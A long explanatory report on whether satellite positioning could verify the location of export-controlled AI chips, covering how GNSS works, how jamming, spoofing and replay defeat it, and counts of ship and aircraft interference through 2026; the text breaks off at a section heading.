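# Satellite positioning under jamming and spoofing as a basis for verifying where AI chips are

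## What does a satellite position prove about where a device is?

Under export controls, the United States and other countries forbid manufacturers to ship the most advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, to certain places and buyers without permission. These controls apply to the sale but not to what happens afterwards, when a buyer may resell a chip or carry it over another border. Officials call it diversion when a chip moves to a place or user for which its export was not authorised.

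To catch diversion, a regulator needs to know where the chips are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that export officials had no accurate and reliable way to learn this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying chip location as an unsolved problem. US lawmakers have drafted bills that would require location verification.

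A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a fleet of satellites whose radio signals let a receiver compute its own position. The United States runs GPS, the European Union Galileo, China BeiDou and Russia GLONASS. Receivers are cheap and work almost anywhere under open sky. Denning and MacDoran proposed using them for export control in *Location Based Authentication* (1996). Computers would prove their location with satellite "location signatures", and a server could refuse to release controlled software to anyone outside the permitted borders. They wrote, "Even if a host name can be spoofed, its location cannot." In 2010, *Secure Location Verification*, by Becker, Lo and colleagues, pointed out that the proposal needed a trusted satellite receiver at both ends, and that someone could deceive the system with false signals.

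IAPS puts GPS accuracy at about 3 metres in good conditions and within about 100 metres in most others. In one of its worked examples, a Russian company runs a chip in the exclave of Kaliningrad and makes it appear to be in Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 kilometres away. A working GPS receiver can easily tell the two cities apart, but a distant regulator may have no reason to believe the coordinates it receives.

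### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts a ranging code and a navigation message. The ranging code is a fixed pattern of ones and zeros that is different for every GPS satellite. The navigation message is a slow stream of data describing the satellite's orbit and clock error. On the original civil GPS signal, L1 C/A, the code is 1,023 bits long and repeats every millisecond, while the satellite sends the message at 50 bits per second.

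The receiver holds its own copy of each code. It slides the copy along the incoming signal until the two line up, which gives the signal's time of arrival on the receiver's clock. It then subtracts the time the signal left the satellite and multiplies the difference by the speed of light. The result is the measured range, called the pseudorange because it is never exactly the true distance.

Clocks are the main reason. One bit of the code lasts just under a microsecond, and light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond (299,792,458 metres per second × 0.000001 seconds). A receiver whose clock runs one microsecond fast therefore measures every range about 300 metres too long. At one millisecond the error is 300 kilometres, enough to put a device in the wrong country. The range equation makes this explicit. For satellite number *i*:

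$$\rho_i = r_i + c\,\delta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the measured range, $r_i$ the true distance from the satellite to the receiver's antenna, $c$ the speed of light, $\delta$ the receiver's clock error, and $\varepsilon_i$ the remaining error. *Stand-Alone Positioning*, a Stanford textbook chapter, attributes $\varepsilon_i$ to small errors in the satellite's orbit and clock data, delays in the upper and lower atmosphere, reflections from nearby objects, and noise. These errors usually amount to metres.

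The navigation message supplies each satellite's position, so the distance $r_i$ depends only on the receiver's three unknown coordinates:

$$r_i = \sqrt{(x_i-x)^2+(y_i-y)^2+(z_i-z)^2}$$

A receiver must solve for its clock error as well as its three position coordinates, so it needs four equations, one from each of four satellites. Penn State's *The Navigation Solution*, a teaching page for surveyors, notes that a receiver can use an ordinary quartz clock because the calculation yields the clock's error along with the position.

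A one-dimensional example shows how a receiver can work out both its position and its clock error. Two beacons are 3,000 metres apart on a straight road. A receiver between them measures 1,300 metres to beacon A and 2,300 metres to beacon B. These ranges add up to 3,600 metres, 600 more than the distance between the beacons. A clock error changes both ranges by the same amount, so each must be 300 metres too long. The receiver's clock is therefore one microsecond fast, and the receiver is 1,000 metres from A.

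Now suppose a disturbance adds a further 300 metres to the range from A alone, making it 1,600. The same arithmetic puts the receiver 1,150 metres from A with a clock error of 1.5 microseconds. This answer is wrong, but the calculation doesn't reveal the error, because with exactly as many measurements as unknowns, practically any set of ranges has a solution that fits it exactly. A receiver that tracks more than four satellites has more measurements than unknowns, so it can test whether they agree with one another. That test catches a single bad range but is much less able to detect a whole set of false ranges that are consistent.

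### Weak signals in a published format

GNSS satellites orbit at around 20,000 kilometres (*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, 2025), so little of the power they transmit reaches any one antenna. The official GPS specification, *IS GPS 200N*, sets the minimum power of the L1 C/A signal near the ground at −158.5 dBW, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

The signal is weaker than the random electrical noise in the receiver. Becker and colleagues put it roughly 20 decibels below the noise, or at about a hundredth of the noise's power. The receiver can recover the signal only because it already has the code. When its copy lines up with the incoming pattern, the contributions of all 1,023 bits add together, while the noise mostly cancels out.

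Satellite signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a low-power transmitter there can overwhelm them. A transmitter 20 kilometres from the receiver is a thousand times closer than a satellite overhead. Received power falls with the square of distance, so if both send the same power towards the receiver, the transmitter's signal arrives a million times stronger.

The other weakness is that the signal format is public. Civil receivers need the codes, so the US government publishes them, along with the layout of the navigation message. A spoofer can learn what a genuine signal looks like from the same document that manufacturers use to build receivers. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025) attributes the vulnerability of civil signals to spoofing to these public codes. Secret codes would reduce the risk, but someone would have to keep the keys secret,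 and in practice mostly military signals use such codes.

Receivers have been slow to adopt newer civil signals. In March 2026, when interference was disrupting navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said that many ships use only the older L1 C/A signal. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) quotes him as saying that the GPS receivers built into every aircraft now flying also use only L1 C/A.

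### Jamming, spoofing and replay

Jamming is radio interference that prevents a receiver from picking up satellite signals, so it cannot compute a position. Encrypting the signals does not help, because a receiver cannot decrypt a signal it cannot pick out of the noise. Spoofing is the transmission of false satellite signals that make a receiver compute a wrong position or time. *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025), the European Space Agency's account of an annual test event in Norway, quotes air ambulance pilot Lars Amdal as saying that under jamming "all our systems go black". Amdal thinks spoofing is worse, because the position on the display moves and the crew cannot tell whether the aircraft or the signal is responsible.

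A regulator cannot tell from a missing position alone whether the receiver was jammed, broken, or working properly under a concrete roof. PanamNav built a payment-security system in 2012 that, according to Inside GNSS's *Location Authentication*, sorted phones' reports into "OK", "Indoor", "Fake GPS" and "Attack", and did not require a location from customers who were indoors. A similar exemption would excuse most AI chips, because they operate indoors.

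In replay, also called meaconing, a receiver picks up genuine satellite signals that someone has recorded or relayed, so that they arrive at a later time or in another place. ESA classes replay as a form of spoofing but notes that it is harder to detect than ordinary spoofing, because the satellite did broadcast that code and message. Only the timing is wrong, and the receiver uses timing to calculate its distance from each satellite. According to Chassagne (2011), *Method of providing an authenticable time-and-location indication*, a patent application from the European Commission, replay can under certain conditions deceive even receivers that use encrypted signals.

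Some specialists use "spoofing" to mean more than sending false radio signals. Scott (2021), a GPS signal designer, told the board that advises the US government on satellite navigation that spoofing is any attempt to control a *reported* position, with or without radio signals. Malicious software, a doctored map or a lie would all count. The narrower sense is more convenient for describing what happened to a receiver, but Scott's is closer to what a regulator worries about.

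### Computing a position and proving it

A driver using a phone for directions and a toll operator billing that driver by the kilometre may rely on the same receiver. The driver wants a correct position, while the operator wants assurance that the billed position is where the car really was, even though the driver can save money if it is wrong.

Becker and colleagues distinguish location self-verification, in which party A can be sure that A was at a certain place at a certain time, from location verification, in which another party B can be sure that A was there. Chassagne, with road tolls and car insurance in mind, draws the same line between authenticating the signal, which serves the receiver's user, and authenticating the reported position, which serves a third party. Scott calls the two "anti-spoof" at the receiver and "proof of location" at the remote client. Export control is a problem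 of location verification. The holder, meaning whoever has physical control of the chip or the receiver, generally does not need a satellite to find out which building it is in. The verifier (the regulator, the manufacturer or a third party) does not know where the chip is and has only what the holder's equipment sends.

Chassagne also explains why solving one problem does not solve the other. Authenticating the signals alone doesn't help a third party, because somebody could have forged the position after the receiver computed it. Even if the third party is sure that nobody altered the computed position, the receiver may have computed it from false signals.

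### The five links

Suppose the regulator receives a message that chip 4711 is at 54.35° north, 18.65° east, in Gdańsk. A position is the result of a device's calculation. This one is evidence about chip 4711 only if the signal, the antenna, the receiver, the report, and the match between the receiver and the chip can all be trusted.

**The signal.** The ranges must come from signals that arrived directly from real satellites and on time. Spoofing and replay undermine this link, and jamming breaks it. Signal authentication is cryptographic proof that all or part of a satellite signal came from the real system. It strengthens this link but not the other four, and how much it helps depends on which part of the signal the proof covers.

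The distance in the range equation is from the satellite to the antenna, but the electronics that compute the position can be somewhere else. If the antenna is on the roof and the receiver is in the basement, the receiver correctly computes the position of the roof. A cable that delays every signal by half a microsecond adds 150 metres to every measured range. But the delay is the same for all the satellites, so it ends up in the clock term, as the beacon example suggests, and doesn't change the position. *Stand-Alone Positioning* makes the same point about delays inside the receiver's own hardware.

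This is harmless when the antenna and the device are in the same building. But the coordinates are those of the antenna, so a verifier has to establish separately where the device is relative to it. Becker and colleagues regard this as the biggest problem for every passive method, meaning one in which the verifier examines only the signals that a device has received. Such a method can show that somebody has access to a signal from the claimed place, but not that they are there. The problem is hard to avoid in data centres, where IAPS doubts that a chip surrounded by metal racks and radio noise could receive satellite signals consistently without an antenna elsewhere.

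The receiver's hardware and software must calculate the position faithfully. Chassagne lists bugs, worms and viruses as threats at this stage. He argues that even if one organisation vouched for the signals and another for the reported positions, both would depend on the same receiver being tamper-proof, so it would remain "the weak link in the chain of trust". He proposes tamper-resistant hardware and a fingerprint of the receiver's software in each report, so that an outside authority can see whether anyone has altered the program. This weakness is a problem for a chip regulator because the receiver sits on the chip holder's premises, where the holder could tamper with it.

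Someone can change or replace a device's coordinates after the receiver calculates them and before they reach the regulator's database, or invent them without any calculation. The Inside GNSS article on PanamNav's work discusses phone apps that replace the true location with one the user chooses, and concludes that software can fake a position even after the phone has received authenticated signals. Unlike victims of ordinary malware, users install these apps on purpose and benefit from them. A digital signature from the receiver would expose any change made after signing, but it would not show whether the signed position was correct.

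The regulator asked about chip 4711, but the coordinates describe only the position of an antenna and the receiver attached to it. A toll unit usually travels with its vehicle, whereas an AI chip and a satellite receiver are separate components unless a manufacturer combines them. IAPS expects that manufacturers would rather not give up scarce space on the chip for additional hardware. A chip can prove its identity remotely through attestation, a cryptographic exchange that depends on a secret key inside the chip. Attestation would show that the regulator is dealing with chip 4711, but not that the chip was near the receiver when the receiver computed its position in Gdańsk.

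## How often have ships received false or missing positions?

Nobody logs the positions that every ship's satellite receiver computes. The public record consists of crew reports, which naval liaison offices collect, and tracks from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts each ship's identity and position. Almost every published count of affected ships comes from AIS.

### How AIS records a false position

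A ship's AIS transmitter takes its coordinates from the ship's satellite receiver and broadcasts them every few seconds to other ships and coastal stations. Tracking companies use these messages to map ships' positions. The transmitter has nothing to check the coordinates against, so if the receiver computes a wrong position, the transmitter broadcasts it under the ship's real name.

Analysts therefore look for tracks that no ship could have sailed. At 12 knots a tanker covers about 22 kilometres in an hour, so if its broadcast position jumps 80 kilometres inland within a few minutes, that position is false. The messages also carry the ship's heading, which normally comes from a compass, so a track that runs west for an hour while the bow points north is suspicious too. Analysts then count the ships with such tracks in one region over some period, usually a day.

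The method misses some ships and wrongly includes others. It can miss a ship whose false position is only a few hundred metres from the true one, because the track still looks plausible. A gap in a track can come from a jammed receiver or from a crew switching the transmitter off. Some false tracks are made without interfering with satellite signals. BIMCO's *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), guidance from an association of shipowners, describes attackers who put fake AIS ships near a vessel's course to make it turn. Some ships also falsify their own positions.

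Many of the widely quoted counts come from Windward, a company that sells maritime tracking. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* uses "GPS jamming" for both lost and false signals, so the company's totals do not separate jamming from spoofing.

AIS also spreads position errors to ships whose own receivers work properly, because their screens plot whatever coordinates neighbouring ships send. "It's just chaos on your electronic chart display," Todd Humphreys says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and the largest ships need kilometres to slow down or turn. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* considers it more dangerous for captains not to know where other ships are than to lose track of their own positions.

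### The record before 2025

In June 2017 the master of a ship near the Russian port of Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea, told the US Coast Guard that GPS was placing the vessel at Gelendzhik airport. At least 20 ships in the area had the same problem. In 2019 C4ADS, a research group in Washington, searched AIS data for similar displacements in its study *Above Us Only Stars*. It found 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria, which had affected 1,311 civilian ships since February 2016.

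Iran seized the British-flagged tanker Stena Impero in the Strait of Hormuz in July 2019. The US Department of Transportation then warned shipping companies that Iran was using GPS interference and false radio calls with little or no notice, according to BICOM, a British research centre on Israel. In April 2024, more than 100 cargo ships in the eastern Mediterranean appeared to jump to Beirut airport, according to Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf*.

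### Two accidents in 2025

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), the British office that takes incident reports from merchant ships in the region, said that several vessels had reported hours of GPS interference there. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) describes large jumps in the ship's AIS track, including one to a point about 80 kilometres inland.

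Windward and Pole Star Global, another tracking company, blamed interference. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, quotes Pole Star's Steve Bomgardner, who concluded that false signals had misled the crew about where they were. But both companies are vendors, not accident investigators. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reported that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause.

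The AIS jumps are good evidence that something disturbed the ship's receiver, but weaker evidence about the cause of the grounding, because nobody would steer by a position 80 kilometres inland. If interference caused the grounding, the crew or the autopilot must have followed a position that was wrong but believable, and the evidence for that would be in the ship's bridge records. This can happen, because interference may set off no alarm and may show only as a mismatch with the radar or a sudden jump from the last position, according to *Prepare for the unexpected* by the Mission to Seafarers, a charity for ships' crews.

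A month later Israel and Iran went to war. Windward's *Middle East on the Precipice* counted an average of 972 affected ships a day in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz between 15 and 18 June, ranging from 693 on the Monday to 1,155 on the Tuesday. False positions put some ships in Iranian ports and others in the Omani desert. Official reports for the same days give no comparable count, but the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which a US-led naval coalition runs from Bahrain, described "persistently high levels of electronic interference".

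Early on that Tuesday, 17 June, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off the coast of the United Arab Emirates and caught fire. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* reported sustained interference with Front Eagle as it left the Gulf and presented the accident as a sign of a growing threat.

In a statement carried by the state news agency WAM (2025), the UAE's energy ministry cited preliminary information that one of the vessels had made a navigational misjudgement. Reuters' *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says* noted that the ministry did not link the collision to the interference. JMIC and Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, also attributed the collision to navigational error.

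*Tankers collide in Strait of Hormuz* gives the most detailed reasons for that view. Richard Smale, the tracking manager at Lloyd's List and a former deck officer, found that Front Eagle's AIS had suffered interference on 15 June, more than 24 hours before the collision. Windward puts the interference within hours of the collision. Smale thinks that Adalynn turned to port, that Front Eagle's crew may not have noticed, and that Front Eagle then turned to starboard into Adalynn's path. At close quarters at night, officers rely mainly on radar and their eyes.

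Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* says the extent of interference's role is undetermined, but that it "unquestionably played a role" because missing or false GPS data must have added to the crews' workload. That is possible, but the argument doesn't rest on evidence from these two ships. The article also describes AIS plots in which both ships turn towards each other just before impact. If the tracks were clean enough to show the turns, the receivers were probably working at that moment. On the published evidence, navigational error is the more likely cause.

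On 4 October, Qatar's transport ministry suspended all navigation at sea because of GPS problems. According to Freight News' *UKMTO warns of AIS jamming in Red Sea region*, by 6 October ships could sail again in daylight, but pleasure craft and fishing boats had to stay within 12 nautical miles of the shore. UKMTO then repeated advice that JMIC had first given in May. As The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference* summarises it, ships should not depend on electronic navigation and autopilots alone and should check positions by traditional means.

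### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, GPS interference had affected more than 1,100 of the roughly 10,000 vessels in the area, according to Windward's *Widespread GPS Jamming Hits 1,000-plus Ships in the Middle East*.

The maps showed many ships in impossible positions. About a dozen, including tugs, appeared at Al Hamra airport in the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah. Others appeared at the Barakah nuclear power plant or on land in Iran. One very large tanker waiting off Qatar to load appeared in six different areas in a day. Hundreds of vessels seemed to be sailing in circles. A specialist interviewed by Scientific American said the ships were not actually circling, and suspects that the circles are a default pattern in certain cheap spoofing devices.

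A week later, Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* reported more than 1,650 affected ships on 7 March, spread from Kuwait to Muscat in Oman, and many of the circles had become zigzags. The refuelling anchorage at Fujairah had almost emptied after an attack on its fuel tanks, but the map for 8 March showed a dense crowd of ships there, which Windward attributes to interference.

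On 10 March the ship-tracking platform MarineTraffic picked up tracks of vessels apparently heading in straight lines for the strait. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that MarineTraffic rejected these tracks because they did not fit the ships' reported headings or their other movements at the time. The tracks looked much more ordinary than a tanker at an airport, so a casual reader of the map could easily have believed them. The energy analysts at Kpler, who use AIS to follow oil shipments, had to add filters against false port calls and crossings of the strait.

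Several organisations counted ships or incidents in those weeks:

| When (2026) | Who counted | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, first 24 hours | Windward | vessels of all kinds | more than 1,100 |
| 28 February | Lloyd's List | cargo-carrying ships | 276 |
| 2 March | Lloyd's List | cargo-carrying ships | 420 |
| 7 March | Windward | vessels of all kinds | more than 1,650 |
| 24 hours to 10 March | JMIC, as Schuler reports | disruption events | more than 600 |
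| January to March | Windward | events worldwide | about 978,000 |

Windward's total for the first day is four times that of Lloyd's List, probably in large part because Lloyd's List left out tugs and other working vessels. Windward puts 98% of its 978,000 events in the Gulf, which comes to more than 10,000 a day even when spread over the whole quarter, while Lloyd's List recorded 672 incidents on 2 March. The two companies cannot be counting the same thing, and Windward's article doesn't define "event".

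Windward's own figures also conflict sometimes. Its first report gives 1,100 ships in 24 hours, but its later overview gives 1,100 for the first two weeks of the war in one place and 1,650 in another. The order of magnitude is reliable, because Lloyd's List and JMIC also found hundreds of ships or events a day, but the second digit is not.

JMIC's figure is the closest to an official count. JMIC described it as the sum of open-source monitoring and maritime reports, so it may include some of the same AIS data that the companies use.

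These totals don't measure how long each ship was without a good position. A daily count includes a ship once, whether it lost its position for three hours or all day. Only Lloyd's List published a typical duration, three to four hours per event. In the first days of the war it logged 1,735 events on 655 ships, or between two and three per ship, which comes to roughly eight to eleven hours for the average affected ship. Windward left out very brief cases in June 2025 but gave no cut-off.

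The counts are even weaker evidence of who was transmitting, because an AIS track shows where a ship appeared to be but not the direction the false signal came from. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told Lloyd's List that the most likely source was Iran's neighbours, who were trying to protect themselves from drones and missiles, but he also thought that Iran was trying to deny use of the strait. According to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory, Humphreys also thinks that the interference came from both sides, and that Gulf states may have accepted disruption on their own shores to divert Iranian drones. The specialist in Scientific American places a likely spoofer on the Iranian coast.

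### From March to November 2026

Faragher expected the interference to outlast the exchange of missiles, and it did. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but in May, while it still held, BIMCO told shipowners to assume that satellite positioning would be unavailable or unreliable for the entire passage through the strait. It advised crews to practise for loss of the signal and buy paper charts before setting out, and to choose landmarks in advance so that they could check the satellite position against a radar fix.

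The ceasefire ended in July, and the official reports since then contain almost no numbers. In August, UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) found that reports of interference were still below their March peak and judged physical attack a greater concern than interference. But AIS showed about 90% fewer ships passing through the strait than before the war, so the fall in reports is weak evidence that the interference itself had eased. UKMTO also notes that its AIS figures miss ships that pass through with their transmitters off. Some crews turned theirs off because a live transmitter can help an attacker find the ship.

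In its advisory of 24 September, JMIC (2026) described recurring interference in the Gulf, consistent with its earlier reports. On 12 November, JMIC (2026) wrote that navigation interference had increased in the Gulf, persisted in the Strait of Hormuz and remained "a credible concern" in the Gulf of Oman. It also mentioned localised disruption in the eastern Mediterranean, where it otherwise rated the threat as low. The November advisory gives the number of attacks and passages through the strait, but not the number of ships with false positions.

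The press report *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) put the number of ships affected by interference in November at up to 1,000 a day and described international shipping companies retraining crews in traditional navigation. If that figure is right, the number was close to what Windward had measured on the first day of the war, eight and a half months earlier. JMIC's advisory supports the claim that interference was rising but can't confirm the number.

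In October the British government had also told the maritime sector to plan for GPS disruption and to practise with alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

### Regions, not ships

The Gulf dominates the 2026 figures, but ships elsewhere are affected too. Windward counted about 11,600 affected vessels worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 6,700 in the fourth. In the fourth quarter, before the Iran war, 57% of events were in the Gulf and nearly 20% in the Black Sea. About 750 ships were affected at Russia's Pacific oil ports around Nakhodka, and in December interference appeared off Venezuela for the first time, as US warships gathered there. A Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships identified 22 spoofing hot spots, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a notice from a foundation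 that campaigns for backups to GPS.

Interference in these places seems to be linked to the threat of attack. Windward finds it at all of Russia's oil export ports and attributes it to defence against drones, and the Gulf hot spots lie near military sites and ports that have come under attack. A government that disrupts satellite positioning to protect a building or harbour from drones affects every receiver within range, and it may continue for as long as it fears attack, which in the Gulf has meant months. Hundreds of ships can show false positions at once without anyone having targeted them.

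False positions are a serious problem for people who track ships remotely. Banks, insurers and charterers use AIS to check whether a vessel has called at a port under sanctions, and in March 2026 Windward found that false positions at Iranian ports were setting off alerts about ships that had never been there. Unlike a captain, who can check the ship's position by eye or radar, a compliance officer has only the reported coordinates. A regulator who receives a reported position for a chip is in the same situation.

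Windward does not treat a ship's presence in a jammed area as a sign of misconduct in itself, because the interference is a condition of the area and not something the ship did. This is fair to honest shipowners, but it also gives cover to dishonest ones. Faragher told Lloyd's List that interference can hide illegal transfers of cargo between ships by obscuring their real positions. Windward therefore compares AIS with satellite radar and photographs, which show a ship regardless of what its transmitter reports.

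## How often have aircraft received false or missing positions?

Airliners record how their satellite receivers perform in flight, so the figures for aircraft are better than those for ships. The longest series comes from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, whose data programme takes in more than 300 operators. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the rate at which aircraft lost the GPS signal:

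| Year | GPS loss events per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

Aircraft lost satellite positioning once for every 17 or 18 recorded flights in 2025, about twice the 2021 rate. More than half of the rise came in 2024. The 2025 rate may still go up because airlines can submit records late.

IATA's series covers 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, roughly a fifth of the world's commercial flights in that period, and records about 1.5 million losses of GPS. The data come from the aircraft, so the count doesn't depend on pilots filing reports. But airlines choose whether to take part, so the rate can rise when a carrier that flies through the Middle East joins, even if interference hasn't changed. IATA also counts losses rather than affected flights, so a flight that loses GPS three times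 presumably adds three to the total.

Aircraft can also lose satellite positioning without jamming. IATA lists solar storms and signal reflections among the other causes, and receivers can fail. These probably explain little of the increase, because the worst areas are around conflict zones, and solar storms would not be concentrated there.

The series is a poor measure of spoofing because a spoofed receiver still computes a position from the signal it receives, so it may never register a loss. In February 2026, IATA was still developing a way to identify spoofing in its flight data.

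Late in 2026 Careen, IATA's head of operations and safety, reported in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that signal-loss events recorded by the same programme had risen 60% since 2023. The published rate rose only 43% between 2023 and 2025. If Careen means the rate, it has climbed to about 64 per 1,000 flights, or one loss for every 16 flights. If he means the number of events, some of the increase may come from a larger number of recorded flights.

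### What aircraft broadcasts reveal

The main evidence of false positions comes from ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their position, much as ships use AIS. Each aircraft also broadcasts a Navigation Integrity Category (NIC), an estimate of how good that position is. The NIC runs from 0, for a position that may be wrong by more than 20 nautical miles, to 11, for one within 7.5 metres.

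The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the NIC to rank airspaces by interference, treating 7 as the border between good and bad (EASA, 2026). It counts an aircraft as a possible jamming case only if the aircraft had broadcast a good signal for long enough earlier in the flight and several others in the same area had the same trouble. This excludes most aircraft that just have a faulty receiver. EASA then divides the number of aircraft with a bad NIC by the total number of aircraft in that airspace that day, and averages the result over 7 and 30 days.

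On 25 November 2026 the 7-day list had 43 airspaces, led by Ankara, the Emirates, Yangon, Lahore and Jeddah. The Emirates was not among the 49 airspaces on the 30-day list, which is hard to reconcile with its second place on the 7-day list because the 30-day average includes the same week. A single week's ranking should therefore be read with caution.

A more basic weakness of the NIC is that the aircraft's own receiver produces it. A full set of false but consistent signals can pass the receiver's check, so the aircraft may broadcast a wrong position with a high quality score. *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), from OPSGROUP, a membership organisation of pilots, dispatchers and controllers, notes that engineers never designed this check to protect against spoofing.

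EASA therefore also looks for pairs of positions that imply an impossible speed, as analysts do with ships. In both cases, the check can miss a false track that looks plausible, and OPSGROUP has seen false positions that imitate realistic flight paths.

Public websites such as GPSJAM turn the same broadcasts into coloured maps. Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*, warns that viewers often assume these maps show radio conditions on the ground or have complete coverage. Conditions on the ground can differ because an airliner at 10,700 metres has a clear line to transmitters up to about 370 kilometres away, while hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth hide nearly all of them from a receiver in the street. A red patch over a city is therefore weak evidence that receivers on the ground there have a problem, and the maps can miss a small jammer in a car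 park.

The maps also cover only places where aircraft fly. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia invaded in 2022, and the only Ukrainian airspace on either of EASA's November lists is Simferopol, in occupied Crimea. The absence of the rest of Ukraine from those lists doesn't mean that satellite signals there are free of interference.

Aircraft manufacturers can collect better evidence from inside the aircraft. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes Boeing's GPS Event Monitor, which logs the symptoms of interference on each aircraft and where the aircraft was at the time, and Boeing receives the data.

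### How many flights receive false positions

Spoofing became a regular problem for airlines in September 2023, when about 20 crews flying near Baghdad reported it to OPSGROUP. Some could no longer navigate by themselves and had to ask controllers for headings.

OPSGROUP's workgroup on spoofing estimated that 41,000 flights received false positions between 15 July and 15 August 2024. Swiss analysts produced the estimate by searching ADS-B data. That is about 1,300 flights a day, or a little over 1% of the world's commercial flights. The loss rate in IATA's series for 2024 was 5.6 per 100 flights, so on these figures missing positions were several times as common as false ones. The comparison is rough, because OPSGROUP's month was exceptionally bad and the analysts could not detect every case.

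The place where the spoofing began could be determined for only 17,000 of the 41,000 flights. OPSGROUP attributes this to jamming, which had often cut off the signal first and left the aircraft without a good last position. Cyprus's airspace was the worst affected. Receivers there mostly placed their aircraft at Beirut airport until 24 August, when most of the false positions moved to Amman. Aircraft over the Black Sea were usually shown at Simferopol airport, and those over the Baltic states at Smolensk.

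Most of these signals were meant for drones and missiles, and OPSGROUP found no evidence that anyone was targeting civil aircraft. One source was a disused oil rig in the Black Sea. Ukraine's navy said Russian forces were using it to interfere with ships. Aircraft overhead picked up the same signals. Spoofing in the area fell sharply after Ukraine destroyed the rig in August 2024.

OPSGROUP has published conflicting figures for GPS spoofing in the months before the summer of 2024. In July, its *400% increase in GPS Spoofing; Workgroup established* (2024) put the average at 200 affected flights a day in the first quarter and 900 in the second. A few weeks later, its *GPS Spoofing Final Report* (2024) gave 300 a day for both quarters and 1,500 for the summer, and called this a 500% increase, though going from 300 to 1,500 is an increase of 400%. Spoofing increased on either estimate, but the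 rise to 1,500 is only 67% if the July figure of 900 is right.

The numbers have also changed as others repeated them. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers, cites the workgroup for a figure of more than 3,000 incidents a day in August 2024, twice the workgroup's own figure. The difference may be because CANSO includes jamming and because one flight can have more than one incident.

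Counts based on crews' reports are much lower. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes Simon Innocent, an executive at the avionics maker Honeywell, who says that EASA received reports of 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of that article, gives the year as 2025. The article is the better source for the year, though it is also second-hand.

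| Period | Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | OPSGROUP, July estimate | spoofed flights | 200 a day |
| April to June 2024 | OPSGROUP, July estimate | spoofed flights | 900 a day |
| 15 July to 15 August 2024 | OPSGROUP | spoofed flights | 41,000, about 1,300 a day |
| August 2024 | CANSO | jamming and spoofing incidents | more than 3,000 a day |
| 2024, or possibly 2025 | EASA, as Aviation Week reports | spoofing reports | 6,000, about 16 a day |
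| January to April 2025 | Barodzka | flights with interference | 122,000, about 1,000 a day |

According to Innocent, real occurrences are believed to be 50 times as frequent as reports. Fifty times 6,000 reports a year is 300,000 occurrences, or about 820 a day. This is close to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) figure of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide for June 2025, cited in *GNSS Interference*, an article from the pilot-training company FlightSafety. The agreement may mean little, since the factor of 50 could come from ADS-B estimates. Still, several sources point to around a thousand spoofed flights a day in 2024 and 2025.

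Reports of interference show the trend better than the total. In its safety report for 2025, IATA found that reports of jamming had risen 67% since 2023 and reports of spoofing 193%. Spoofing has probably grown faster, but reporting rules would also widen the gap. EASA tells airlines that they need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, because the reports had become a burden and ADS-B gives a fuller picture, but it asks them to report all spoofing. Crews also cannot always tell jamming from spoofing, since no cockpit alert distinguishes them.

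Even a perfect count of affected flights would not measure the amount of interference, because airlines change their routes. Careen notes that flights over Syria rose from 4,709 in August 2025 to 17,293 in August 2026, as conflict closed other airspace. If traffic moves into a jammed area, the count rises without any new transmitter.

### What happens on board

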